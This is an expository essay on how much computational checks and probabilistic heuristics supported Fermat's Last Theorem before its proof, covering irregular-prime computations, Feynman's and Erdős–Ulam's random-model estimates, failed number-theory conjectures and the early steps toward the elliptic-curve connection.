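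The irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67. In 1857 Kummer published extra criteria for such primes and concluded that all three satisfied them. Vandiver found gaps in this work in 1920. Dmitry Mirimanoff had given a separate proof for 37 in 1893, but nobody had a valid proof for 59 or 67, which mathematicians had considered settled for more than sixty years. Vandiver supplied new criteria during the 1920s.

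In 1954, Vandiver and the Lehmers used a version better suited to computers. For an irregular prime p, they chose a prime l = kp + 1 smaller than p^2 − p. For each Bernoulli number on Kummer's list that p divides, they calculated a certain product Q and the remainder when Q^k is divided by l. If none of these remainders is 1, the theorem holds for exponent p. A remainder of 1 would have left the exponent undecided. They could then have tried another l, but the smallest suitable l worked every time.

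In a September 1953 letter to the Lehmers, which Corry quotes, Vandiver recalled thinking it "quite probable" that they would soon meet a prime for which the criteria broke down. The long run of successes therefore surprised the person who knew these calculations best. The successes most directly supported a conjecture about class numbers that is now named after him, but they were also favorable to Fermat's Last Theorem.

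### The computations up to four million

Vandiver reached exponent 307 in 1930 with desk calculators and a group of graduate students, and about 620 later in the decade with the Lehmers' help. The Lehmers then ran the problem on the SWAC, an early electronic computer in Los Angeles, which needed three minutes for the largest prime below 2,000. The computation also showed that 389 and 613 are irregular, which the hand calculations had missed. John Selfridge and Barry Pollack announced a limit of 25,000 in 1964, and *The irregular primes to 125000* (1978) raised it to 125,000. *Irregular primes to one million* followed in 1992.

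Buhler, Crandall and colleagues (1993), in *Irregular Primes and Cyclotomic Invariants to Four Million*, used the spare time of about a hundred workstations over several months to find irregular primes and verify Fermat's theorem. They estimated that this took 10^15 arithmetic operations, or about ten years' work for one machine. They had very high confidence in their list of irregular primes and had checked each one a second way. Their confidence in the verification of Fermat's theorem was high, "but not nearly as high", because the program would have produced a distinctive output only if something unusual had happened, and it never did. They relied on the agreement of several programs that different people had written at different times.

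Limits were far higher for the first case, in which p divides none of x, y and z. The Lehmers had reached 253,747,889 by 1941, and Andrew Granville and Michael Monagan passed 700 trillion in 1988.

The computations also tested a prediction about how common regular primes are. Kummer's list for p contains (p − 3)/2 numerators. If p divided each of them with probability 1/p, independently, it would divide none with probability

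(1 − 1/p)^((p−3)/2) ≈ e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.6065.

Buhler and colleagues found that 171,548 of the 283,145 odd primes below four million (60.59%) are regular. This is strong evidence that infinitely many primes are regular, and so that Fermat's theorem holds for infinitely many prime exponents. But it is not a proof, and the mathematician Harold Edwards warned in 1977 that the theorem might still be false for every prime beyond some large bound.

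### How likely an early counterexample was

How much should all this have raised anyone's credence? As in the earlier example with invented odds, the likelihood ratio depends on a single number f, the probability that, if the theorem is false, it already fails for some exponent up to the limit:

likelihood ratio = 1/(1 − f).

Estimating f requires an assumption about where the first counterexample would lie, as well as the computations, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. The first failure can't be assumed equally likely at every exponent. There are infinitely many exponents, so any finite batch would have a share of zero, and no amount of checking would count as evidence.

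Suppose first that someone has no idea of the scale of the first failing exponent, if there is one. They think it is below 10^100 and equally likely to lie in any of the hundred ranges from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on. Four million is about 10^6.6, so f, the chance that the checks would have found a failure if the theorem were false, is 0.066, and the likelihood ratio is 1.07. Odds of 4 to 1 on the theorem rise to 4.3 to 1, and credence rises from 0.80 to 0.81. Under this assumption, raising the limit from 125,000 to four million increased the odds by less than 2%.

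Now suppose that a solution is much less likely at large exponents, with the probability of a first failure at the prime p proportional to 1/p^2. The sum of 1/p^2 over the odd primes is about 0.202, and the primes above four million contribute less than 0.00000002 of that. The likelihood ratio is then around 13 million. Most of the later computing would still have been unnecessary, because the exponents 3, 5 and 7 account for 85% of the total, and Lamé proved the last of these cases in 1839.

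Somebody who cannot choose between these assumptions, and gives each a probability of one half, gets a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, much closer to 1.07 than to 13 million. This is because their f is the average of 0.066 and nearly 1, or about 0.53. If there is a substantial chance that a counterexample would be far out of reach, checking cases can do little more than rule out the alternatives in which it would be nearby.

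### The next case and every case

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession looks like a way to avoid these assumptions. Suppose that each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability r, and that before any trials every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n successes in n trials, the probability that the next m trials also succeed is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With n = 283,145, the number of odd primes below four million, the rule gives a probability of 0.9999965 that Fermat's theorem holds for the next prime exponent. The probability that it holds for all of the next 283,146 is only one half, and the probability that it holds for all of the next m prime exponents falls to 0 as m grows without limit. Under the rule, the theorem is therefore almost certainly false.

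This happens because the rule starts by giving probability zero to r being exactly 1, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Giving r = 1 a positive starting probability fixes this. If that probability is one half, the observed run of successes raises the odds on r = 1 to 283,146 to 1. However, r = 1 does not imply the theorem, because if the theorem failed at a single gigantic exponent, the long-run share of successes would still be 1. The checks are good evidence that failures are rare, but much weaker evidence that there are none. If 1% of prime exponents failed at random, the chance of a run this long without a failure would be less than 1 in 10^1,200.

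### Baker's argument about small numbers

Laplace's rule also treats the checked exponents as a random sample, but they were simply the first ones. The philosopher Alan Baker based an argument on this point in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007), using Goldbach's conjecture as his main example. He calls a number "minute" if a person could write it in ordinary decimal notation, allowing exponents but not exponents of exponents. Every case anyone can check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. Size affects the properties of numbers (primes and squares become rarer as numbers grow, for instance), so the sample is always biased. Baker concluded that checked cases alone should not raise confidence in a general claim about numbers at all.

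Gowers replies that the bias matters only if there is reason to suspect that small cases are unrepresentative, which varies from problem to problem. If he learned that the largest possible value of some simple quantity for networks of n points was n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might well find that very convincing, because anything that made the true formula more complicated would almost certainly have shown up by then. He is more cautious in number theory, where some phenomena appear only at very large numbers.

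Gowers seems right that there can be no general rule here. Baker also concludes much more than his premises support. A biased sample may be weak evidence, but it would be no evidence at all only if a false conjecture were certain to hold in the small cases, and many false conjectures fail there.

In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Baker still says that small numbers are unrepresentative, but he now thinks this makes them a harder test. He compares them to a sample of professional athletes, which is biased but good for testing a claim about the limits of human strength. The numbers up to 1,000 include most of the boundary cases and unusual combinations of properties at which general claims tend to fail. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has to exclude the number 2, and Fermat's theorem has to exclude the exponents 1 and 2. Baker claims only that small cases give some support,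 and he makes an exception for claims that become easier to violate as numbers grow. One such claim is that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways, which first fails at 87,539,319.

### Patterns that failed late

Three well-known cases show how long a false pattern can last. One concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x. The logarithmic integral Li(x), which is the area under the curve 1/ln t from 2 to x, is a good approximation to it. At one million, Li(x) is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. Li(x) was too high at every value anyone had calculated, but in the 1910s John Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (Paseau, 2021) gives an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10^316 for the first number at which this happens.

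Pólya himself made a conjecture of this kind in 1919. He counted the prime factors of each number, including repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to every point he checked, as far as 1,500, at least half of the numbers had an odd count, and he conjectured that this would always be so. Baker recounts that Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails somewhere below e^832 (about 10^361), and that Sherman Lehman found a specific failure two years later. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257.

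Franz Mertens's conjecture of 1897 uses a similar count. It leaves out every number divisible by a square greater than 1, then adds 1 for each remaining number with an even count of prime factors and subtracts 1 for each with an odd count. Mertens conjectured that, for every N greater than 1, the total up to N is smaller in absolute value than √N. His table went up to 10,000. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false, without identifying any N at which it fails.

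These examples count against using the second assumption above as a general default. If first failures nearly always came early, a pattern like Pólya's would hardly ever hold up to 1,500 and then fail. Also, nobody publishes a pattern as a conjecture when it fails at 12, so the false conjectures that get names are mostly those that fail late. A named conjecture has therefore probably passed the easy checks even if it is false.

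But the three cases are closely related, so they count for much less than three independent warnings. Each concerns a running total whose fluctuations depend on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. The fluctuations behave like many waves with unrelated frequencies. The pattern breaks only when many of the waves peak at nearly the same point, which is rare, so the first exception tends to occur at a large number. Specialists also had a reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture before anyone refuted it, because it implied exact relations among the zeros that they thought unlikely. Fermat's equation has no running total that builds up from one exponent to the next. It is more similar to Euler's conjecture about sums of several powers, which also turned out to be false.

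### A proved exponent and a checked even number

Each checked case of Fermat's Last Theorem covers far more than a checked case of Goldbach's conjecture. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10^18, many more cases than the four million exponents checked for Fermat, but each of those checks covers a single number. The sum 3 + 97 confirms the conjecture for 100 and settles nothing about 102. A proof for exponent 5 rules out infinitely many possible counterexamples, including all those with numbers too large to write down. Baker's original complaint therefore applies to only one of the four unknowns in Fermat's equation, the exponent. The checked exponents are all small, but the results hold for x, y and z of any size.

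A proof also gives a reason for the result. One argument of Kummer's proves the theorem for all 171,548 regular primes below four million. It relies only on their regularity, so it would work equally well for a regular prime with a thousand digits. A table of sums of two primes has no comparable argument to support it. The other 39% of prime exponents in that range are less reassuring, because each needed its own calculation and nobody could prove that the calculation would always succeed.

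Goldbach's conjecture has a different advantage, which Baker had already noted in 2007. Larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways, so the small cases are the most likely to fail, and they have all passed. Paseau gives a rough argument for this tendency. There are about N/ln N primes up to N, and so on the order of (N/ln N)^2 pairs of them, shared among the N even numbers up to 2N. The typical even number therefore has on the order of N/(ln N)^2 such sums, or hundreds of trillions near 10^18. Gowers is even more impressed that the counts in the tables closely match a detailed prediction, which treats the primes as random apart from their divisibility by small numbers. Such a prediction could fail in many more ways than the claim that at least one sum exists.

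Proving Fermat's Last Theorem for one exponent is much stronger evidence than checking one even number for Goldbach's conjecture, but the Goldbach checks as a whole may well support their conjecture better than the Fermat checks supported theirs. The Fermat computations found zero solutions at every exponent, so there was no trend to show whether a solution was becoming less likely as the exponent rose.

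## The estimate that treats powers as random numbers

Gowers was impressed by the tables for Goldbach's conjecture because they matched a detailed prediction. A rougher prediction can be made for Fermat's equation without checking any exponents. We can treat the nth powers as if they were scattered at random among the whole numbers, as densely as they really are, and estimate how many solutions there should be. For exponents above 3, there should be hardly any.

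### Counting the expected solutions

The gap between z^n and (z + 1)^n is about n·z^(n−1), so high powers are rare. Near one million, roughly one number in 2,000 is a square, one in 30,000 is a cube and one in 126,000 is a fourth power.

Let x be the larger of the two numbers on the left of Fermat's equation, and let y run from 1 to x. This gives x sums of the form x^n + y^n, all between x^n and 2x^n. An nth power in that range is z^n for some z between x and 2^(1/n)·x, so the range contains about (2^(1/n) − 1)·x of them among its x^n whole numbers. If the sums have nothing to do with the powers, the expected number of solutions for this x is the number of sums times the density of powers:

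x × (2^(1/n) − 1)·x / x^n = (2^(1/n) − 1) / x^(n−2).

Adding this up over all x gives the expected number of solutions. For exponent 3 the terms are about 0.26/x, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. For exponent 4 they are about 0.19/x^2, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The sums for higher exponents converge even faster. We should therefore expect infinitely many solutions for exponents 2 and 3, and few or none for any larger exponent.

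Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) worked out the totals in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They rounded the number of powers in each range down to a whole number, which matters when x is small. For instance, no fourth power lies between 5^4 = 625 and 1,250.

| Exponent | Estimated chance of at least one solution |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.14% |
| 6 and above, together | 0.005% |

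The mathematician Stuart Armstrong gives a cruder version of the estimate that starts from z. There are z^2 pairs of numbers up to z, and their nth powers add up to at most 2z^n, so each pair has a chance of about 1/(2z^n) of hitting z^n exactly. That makes 1/(2z^(n−2)) expected solutions for each z. Summed over every z from 2 upwards and every exponent from 4 upwards, the total is exactly one half, far more than the 3% or so in the table. But half of this total comes from z = 2, which clearly has no solution. The total before any checking therefore means little, and the important quantity is how fast the remainder shrinks once the small numbers have been ruled out.

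In both versions exponent 4 contributes most of the total, and Fermat himself proved the theorem for that exponent. The value of the checked exponents as evidence depended on where a first counterexample would lie. If counterexamples can arise only by chance, the first would almost certainly have a small exponent.

### Erdős and Ulam's theorem

Erdős and Ulam (1971), in *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*, made the assumption of randomness exact by studying sequences that really are random. For a fixed number α greater than 1, they included each whole number m independently with probability proportional to m^(1/α − 1), which nearly always gives a sequence about as dense as the αth powers. They proved that, with probability 1, the equation a + b = c has only finitely many solutions in the sequence if α is greater than 3 and infinitely many if α is 3 or less.

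The first half takes a few lines. The chance that m is in the sequence is about m^(−1 + 1/α), and the expected number of pairs in the sequence that add up to m is about m^(−1 + 2/α). Multiplying these gives m^(−2 + 3/α), and the sum over all m is finite exactly when α is greater than 3. The second half takes more work, because an infinite expected number of solutions does not guarantee any solutions. Erdős and Ulam had to show that the actual number is rarely far from the expected one.

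A reviewer for Zentralblatt MATH, a journal of abstracts, wrote that "speaking very heuristically" the theorem made Fermat's claim true with probability one for exponents above 3. This overstates the theorem, which shows that there are finitely many solutions with probability 1, not that there are none. A random sequence as dense as the fourth powers could easily include 5, 7 and 12, and 5 + 7 = 12. The nth powers are also just one sequence, and a statement that holds for almost all sequences can fail for that one. Erdős and Ulam gave the example of the cubes, which have no solutions and so belong to the exceptional set of probability zero.

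### The presumption of independence

The calculation is ordinary arithmetic except for one step, which treats "this number is a sum of two nth powers" and "this number is an nth power" as unrelated facts and multiplies their probabilities. Christiano and his colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, call this the presumption of independence. Under this principle, someone who has probability estimates for A and B and knows of no connection between them should multiply the estimates to get the chance of both, then revise the result on finding a connection. Christiano and his colleagues credit the principle to Terence Tao, who stated it in 2012 along with a second rule for partly understood cases, which is to account for the known connection and presume independence for the rest.

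The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the two numbers in a pair are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)^2 twin pairs up to N, and so infinitely many. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, accounting for the known connections between the two numbers raises the estimate by only about 30%.

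The paper distinguishes two ways such an estimate can be wrong. One is chance, as when a range that should contain about one twin pair contains none. The other, which the paper calls defeasibility, is that somebody may notice a connection that changes the estimate completely. A figure such as 2.8% measures only the risk from chance, so even an estimate of 100% can be wrong, as the one for consecutive primes was.

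For exponent 4, the known connections between powers change the estimate only slightly. Checking x = 6 by hand lowers it from 2.8% to 2.3%. If x and y share a factor, dividing it out gives a smaller solution, so only pairs without a common factor need counting. These make up 6/π^2 of all pairs, or about 61%, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. It rises to 1.7% because both the sums and the powers are more common near the bottom of each range. Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 5, so a solution with no common factor needs exactly one of x and y to be a multiple of 5. Only a third of the allowed pairs qualify, but their sums are four times as likely to be fourth powers, which raises the estimate by a factor of 4/3, to 2.2%.

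Christiano and colleagues add that other divisors push the estimate in both directions. Some of these corrections are larger than the one they make for 5. The same reasoning with 16 gives a factor of 16/3. But a few corrections of this size matter little compared with simple checking. Once someone has ruled out every x up to 1,000, the uncorrected estimate for exponent 4 falls to about 0.02%.

### Feynman's figure, and one for 1993

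The physicist Richard Feynman made a similar calculation in an undated two-page manuscript that he never published. Batalha (2016), in *费曼用概率方法“巧证”费马定理* (the Chinese translation of an English article), reconstructed it from an account by the historian Silvan Schweber. Feynman began with the chance that a large number N is an nth power. The nth roots of N and N + 1 differ by about

d = N^(1/n) / (nN),

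and he took d to be the probability, without saying why. Batalha's guess at the reasoning is to imagine a line with a mark at every meter and drop a stick d meters long on it. The stick covers a mark with probability d.

Feynman then put x^n + y^n in place of N and added up the chances for all x and y above some bound x0, using an integral instead of a sum. The result is

c_n / (n·x0^(n−3)), where c_n = ∫∫ (u^n + v^n)^(−1 + 1/n) du dv

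and both u and v run from 1 to infinity. (Feynman wrote 0 for the lower limits, which would make c_n infinite. Batalha corrects them.) Feynman concluded that the probability of the theorem being false was "certainly less than 10^-200", and that for his money it was true.

We can get a figure of that size without computers. In any solution, x, y and z are all larger than n, so we can set x0 to n. For large exponents, c_n is close to 1.4/n^2, so the whole expression is about 1.4/n^n. With every exponent up to 100 ruled out, the smallest one left is 101, which gives 1.4/101^101, or about 5 × 10^-203.

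By 1993 the computations had reached four million. At n = 4,000,000 the same expression is about

1 / 10^26,400,000,

and each further exponent adds roughly ten million times less than the one before it, so the infinitely many exponents still open contribute almost nothing beyond the first.

Nobody's doubts about the theorem were as small as this estimate. Suppose a number theorist early in 1993 accepted the calculation and still gave the theorem a credence of only 0.95. Accident can account for about 10^-26,400,000 of the missing 0.05. Practically all the rest has to be doubt about the presumption of independence, since some identity or symmetry might make sums of two nth powers land on nth powers far more often than unrelated numbers would. Checking more exponents lowered the random model's estimate, but that did not reduce this doubt, and the estimate had already been around 10^-637,000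 when the limit stood at 125,000. For the same reason, 10^-200 cannot be anyone's credence in a counterexample. It is only the part of the doubt that one can calculate, which was negligible.

The suspicion was not a silly one, because some similar equations do have structure of this kind. Let the three exponents differ, so that the equation is a^u + b^v = c^w with u, v and w all at least 4. Numbers that are fourth or higher powers are about as dense as the fourth powers alone, so the random model again leads one to expect only finitely many solutions. But

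17^4 + 34^4 = 17^5,

and this is one of an infinite family. For any k,

(2^k + 1)^k + (2(2^k + 1))^k = (2^k + 1)^(k+1),

because the left side is (2^k + 1)^k multiplied by 1 + 2^k. A schoolchild could verify it, and it overturns an estimate that looks just as solid as the one for Fermat's equation. The trick depends on having different exponents. When they are all the same, taking out a common factor only leads back to a smaller solution of the same equation. That disposes of this one identity, and someone in 1993 could still wonder about less obvious ones.

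### Exponent 3

For cubes, the estimate is wrong. It implies infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, with about one for x and y up to 100 and about three for x and y up to a million. Euler proved that there are none. Someone who had searched up to a million without knowing his proof could not have been sure that the estimate was wrong, because it implies about a 5% chance of finding no solutions in that range.

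The fault lies in treating solutions of different sizes as independent. If x^3 + y^3 = z^3 with x larger than y, then

(y(2x^3 + y^3))^3 + (z(x^3 − y^3))^3 = (x(x^3 + 2y^3))^3,

which is another solution in positive whole numbers, and a much larger one. Repeating the step gives infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues use a longer identity to the same effect, and note that a more careful analysis runs it backwards: every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all.

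The cubic equation thus has either a whole family of solutions or none, and averaging the two cases gives a misleading expected number. The equation x^3 + y^3 = 6z^3 has the solution 17^3 + 37^3 = 6 × 21^3, which leads to infinitely many more. The random model gives a similar, slowly growing expected number of solutions for this equation and for Fermat's, so it can't be used to determine which of the two has solutions.

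It is debatable how much this should have worried anyone about larger exponents. The structure in the cubic case removed solutions, while a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would require structure that creates them. Christiano and colleagues also regard such a drastic revision as peculiar to the cubic equation. But cubes are the closest case to the larger exponents, and the identity is far from obvious, so someone who trusted the estimate at exponent 3 because they saw no connection would have been confidently wrong.

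### Euler's conjecture about sums of powers

In 1769 Euler extended Fermat's claim by proposing that it takes at least k different kth powers to add up to another kth power. Three cubes can add up to a cube (3^3 + 4^3 + 5^3 = 6^3) but two cannot, so four fourth powers should be the fewest that can add up to a fourth power.

The random model predicts infinitely many counterexamples to Euler's conjecture, very far apart. If the largest of the k − 1 powers is x^k, there are about x^(k−2) ways to choose the others. Near x^k, about one number in k·x^(k−1) is a kth power, so the expected number of solutions for each x is some constant divided by x. Adding these over all x gives the same borderline sum as for cubes.

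Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published the first counterexample in 1966:

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

The case of fourth powers was still open when Erdős and Ulam wrote in 1971. Although their own method pointed to infinitely many solutions, they remarked that, for all anyone knew, there might be only finitely many for every k. They evidently did not treat the random model as settling the matter. Noam Elkies found a counterexample in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest one:

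95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4.

Without corrections, the expected number of solutions in fourth powers up to X is about 0.1 × ln X. This passes 1 at around 20,000 and is about 1.3 at the size of Frye's solution, so the first counterexample appeared roughly where this estimate would place it. Small numbers also misled people here, since anyone who had checked every x up to 100,000 would have found no counterexample to Euler's conjecture.

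This is the best evidence that the estimate is useful, since its prediction for fourth powers could have failed. But randomness does not fully explain the solutions. Elkies found his using an elliptic curve that yields infinitely many others, so here too the solutions come in families.

### Nahin's objection

The engineer and popular writer Paul Nahin thinks, in *Number-Crunching*, that Feynman's manuscript would have "no mathematical interest at all" if somebody else had written it. One complaint behind this sort of dismissal is that the argument proves nothing, which is true. Another is that things can become rarer and rarer without ever running out, as square numbers do: their proportion among the whole numbers falls to zero, but there are infinitely many of them.

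The second complaint rests on a misunderstanding of the calculation. Feynman added up the chances of a solution over all the remaining numbers, rather than concluding that no solutions exist because nth powers are rare. Such a total can be finite or infinite. The chance that N is a square is about 1/(2√N), and these chances sum to infinity over all N, so the method correctly implies that there are infinitely many squares. For Fermat's equation with exponents above 3, the total is finite, and it is tiny once the small cases are excluded.

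People call reasoning that supports a conclusion without proving it an "argument", and number theorists use this one, which treats powers as random numbers, all the time. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions Erdős and Ulam's paper alongside heuristic work on random logic puzzles and on patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this general kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures, and that about 6% would need the sort of calculation used for Fermat. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments.

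Nahin would have a stronger case if he criticized the lack of rules. Nobody has written down which connections a person must look for before presuming independence, or when to stop looking. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people could put in any true facts about the primes and treat everything else as random, they could support any conclusion by choosing which facts to include. They propose conditions that a systematic method should meet, but know of no method that meets them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that the method should not be able to predict its own errors. Until there is such a method, trusting an estimate means trusting whoever looked for connections and found none. Many capable people had looked in the case of Fermat's equation, which is some reassurance, but it can't be converted into a number with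 200 zeros.

### True for no reason?

In January 1993, five months before Wiles announced his proof, several people argued about this on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. Ilan Vardi had called the theorem a natural phenomenon that needed explaining. David Petry agreed that nobody could say why it had to be true, but he doubted that it was a phenomenon. He argued that people normally reserve that word for improbable things, and that large powers are so sparse that two of them will hardly ever add up to a third.

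The mathematical physicist John Baez (1993), in *Re: Frankly, my dear*, mostly sided with Petry. He called probability here "even more murky than usual", because one replaces a fixed system with a random one and hopes that no important pattern is lost. He also distinguished a probability very close to 1 from a probability of exactly 1, which the Zentralblatt reviewer had blurred. On this reasoning, Fermat's Last Theorem has a probability very close to 1, while the claim that all sufficiently large even numbers are sums of two primes has a probability of exactly 1 because it allows a finite number of exceptions.

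Unlike the later recollections, these messages show how people argued while the question was open. They come from only three people, none of whom seems to have doubted the theorem. They disagreed about whether there had to be a reason it was true. Nobody mentions elliptic curves in the quoted lines, although Ribet's result was by then more than six years old.

Baez also passed on a suggestion from a friend, Bruce Smith, that simple estimates of this kind might make large classes of conjectures probably true even though they have no proof. He hoped that a logician would find a natural example. The physicist Freeman Dyson (2005) offered one in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*: reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5.

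Dyson believes it for the same kind of reason that Feynman gave. For any given number of digits, there are three or four powers of 2 and one or two powers of 5. If the digits behave like random digits, the expected number of matches among d-digit numbers is about 5/10^d. Powers of 2 below a billion are easy to check, and the expected number of matches among all the larger ones is around 6 in ten billion, in line with Dyson's "less than one in a billion".

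He then argued that the statement cannot be proved, because a proof would have to use some non-random property of the digits, and there is none. He contrasted this with the same question about powers of 3 instead of powers of 5, which has a one-line proof. Reversing a number's digits leaves their sum unchanged, and the sum determines whether the number is divisible by 3. No power of 2 is a multiple of 3, so the reverse of a power of 2 is not one either.

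This second argument is much weaker than the first. Calude (2018), in *Dyson Statements that Are Likely to Be True but Unprovable*, asks in what sense the digits are supposed to be random. In the theory of algorithms, a string of digits is random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it, but a very short program can produce any power of 2. The digits also have visible patterns. The last digits of successive powers of 2 repeat the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and *A Challenge From Dyson* (2014) points out that the last five digits of a large power of 5 can take only eight forms. A reader of that article suggested that 2 × 5 = 10 might connect the two sequences in base ten in some unnoticed way. None of this makes the statement likely to be false, but it does mean that failing to see a reason for the statement to be true is far from showing that it has no proof.

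Dyson ended with a method for finding more examples. If each event in an infinite sequence might happen by accident, but the total probability that even one of them does is small, then the statement that none of them happens is probably true, he wrote, but cannot be proved. Fermat's equation with exponent 4 fits this description exactly, but Fermat proved in the seventeenth century that it has no solutions. The equation still fits when all the higher exponents are included, but Wiles had published a proof for them ten years before Dyson wrote.

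## Partial theorems and the link to elliptic curves

The random-model estimate left one serious doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem: an unnoticed identity or symmetry might produce solutions where chance would not. Between 1983 and 1986, number theorists proved several general theorems relevant to this doubt. The last of them linked Fermat's equation to a conjecture that most specialists already believed for other reasons.

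### What the partial theorems excluded

Dividing x^n + y^n = z^n by z^n gives u^n + v^n = 1, where u = x/z and v = y/z are fractions. Solutions in which x, y and z have no common factor therefore correspond to points with rational coordinates on a curve. Every curve has a genus, a whole number that measures how complicated its shape is. *Number Theory as Gadfly* (Mazur, 1991) gives the genus of a smooth curve of degree n as (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. Fermat's curve has genus 0 for exponent 2, 1 for exponent 3, 3 for exponent 4 and 6 for exponent 5. Louis Mordell conjectured in 1922 that a curve of genus 2 or more has only finitely many rational points. Faltings proved this in 1983, so for each exponent above 3 Fermat's equation has at most finitely many solutions without a common factor.

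Faltings's theorem removed a good part of the doubt about structure. The known counterexamples to Euler's conjecture in fourth powers belong to an infinite family, as do the solutions of x^3 + y^3 = 6z^3. Faltings ruled out such a family for Fermat's equation at any single exponent above 3. Suppose (the figures are invented) that someone gave Fermat's Last Theorem a credence of 0.95 and an infinite family at some exponent a credence of 0.03. Ruling out such families raises the credence in Fermat's Last Theorem to 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98.

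Isolated solutions were still possible, and searching could not rule them out because Faltings's proof puts no limit on their size. His theorem also allowed a family with one solution for each exponent. The identity behind 17^4 + 34^4 = 17^5 similarly gives one solution for each k.

In 1985 Andrew Granville and Roger Heath-Brown separately showed that Fermat's Last Theorem holds for "almost all" exponents. If n = mp is a multiple of an odd prime p, then a solution x, y, z with exponent n gives a solution x^m, y^m, z^m with exponent p. There are only finitely many solutions with exponent p, and a given number greater than 1 can be an mth power for only finitely many m, so the theorem can fail at only finitely many multiples of p. This is true of every odd prime up to any limit P. Beyond a certain point, therefore, any exponent at which the theorem fails has no odd prime factor up to P. The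 share of numbers with no such factor shrinks towards zero as P grows, so the failing exponents, if there are any, have density zero.

Granville and Heath-Brown proved that the theorem holds for 100% of exponents, in the sense of density. Mathematicians already had it for about 93% of them, the multiples of 4 or of any odd prime below 125,000. The new result is weaker than it sounds, because the prime exponents were the ones that mattered and primes have density zero. The theorem could have failed at every prime above 125,000 without contradicting the result.

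The other advance of 1985 concerned the first case, in which p divides none of x, y and z. As Corry recounts, Leonard Adleman, Heath-Brown and Étienne Fouvry together proved that it holds for infinitely many primes p. The idea goes back to Germain. For p = 5, 2p + 1 = 11 is also prime, and a fifth power leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 10 on division by 11. If none of x, y and z were a multiple of 11, x^5 and y^5 would each leave 1 or 10, but their sum would then leave 0, 2 or 9, so it could not equal z^5. One of the three numbers is therefore a multiple of 11, and Germain showed that one of them must then be a multiple of 5 as well. The same argument works whenever 2p + 1 is prime. Nobody could prove that there are infinitely many such p, so Adleman and Heath-Brown widened the criterion to other primes of the form l = kp + 1. This required enough primes l for which l − 1 has a prime factor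 larger than l^(2/3), and Fouvry proved that they exist.

Their theorem does not identify any particular p, and it does not cover the second case, in which p divides one of the three numbers. The second case had always been the harder one. According to MacTutor, Germain had proved the first case for every odd prime below 100 when the second was still open for exponent 5. A prime near a million divides at least one of three randomly chosen numbers only about three times in a million, but a counterexample would not be a random triple, so this rarity does not make the second case minor. At the start of 1993 nobody had proved the whole theorem for infinitely many prime exponents.

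### Elliptic curves and modular forms

An elliptic curve over the rational numbers is an equation such as y^2 = x^3 + ax + b, where a and b are rational and the right-hand side has no repeated root. One way to study such a curve is to count its solutions modulo a prime l. These are the pairs of remainders x and y, each from 0 to l − 1, for which the two sides differ by a multiple of l. There are usually about l solutions, and the useful quantity is the shortfall, l minus the number of solutions. Helmut Hasse proved that the shortfall always lies between −2√l and 2√l.

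Ribet (1995), in *Galois Representations and Modular Forms*, uses the curve y^2 + y = x^3 − x^2 as an example. Modulo 2, all four pairs of remainders are solutions, so the shortfall is 2 − 4 = −2. Now take an infinite product that appears to have nothing to do with this curve:

q(1 − q)^2(1 − q^2)^2(1 − q^3)^2… × (1 − q^11)^2(1 − q^22)^2(1 − q^33)^2…

Multiplying it out gives q − 2q^2 − q^3 + 2q^4 + q^5 + 2q^6 − 2q^7 and so on.

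| Prime l | Solutions modulo l | Shortfall | Coefficient of q^l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |
| 13 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns agree at every prime except possibly 11, where the curve degenerates and the comparison does not apply.

The series is special because of its symmetries. Put q = e^(2πiz), where z is a complex number with positive imaginary part, and call the resulting function f(z). Then

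f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)^2·f(z)

for all integers a, b, c and d with ad − bc = 1 and c a multiple of 11. A function that has these symmetries with N in place of 11, and also vanishes at certain boundary points, is a modular form of level N. (There are other kinds of modular form, but the argument needs only this one.) Few functions meet such demands. Apart from constant multiples, there is exactly one at level 11, and there are none at levels 1 to 10.

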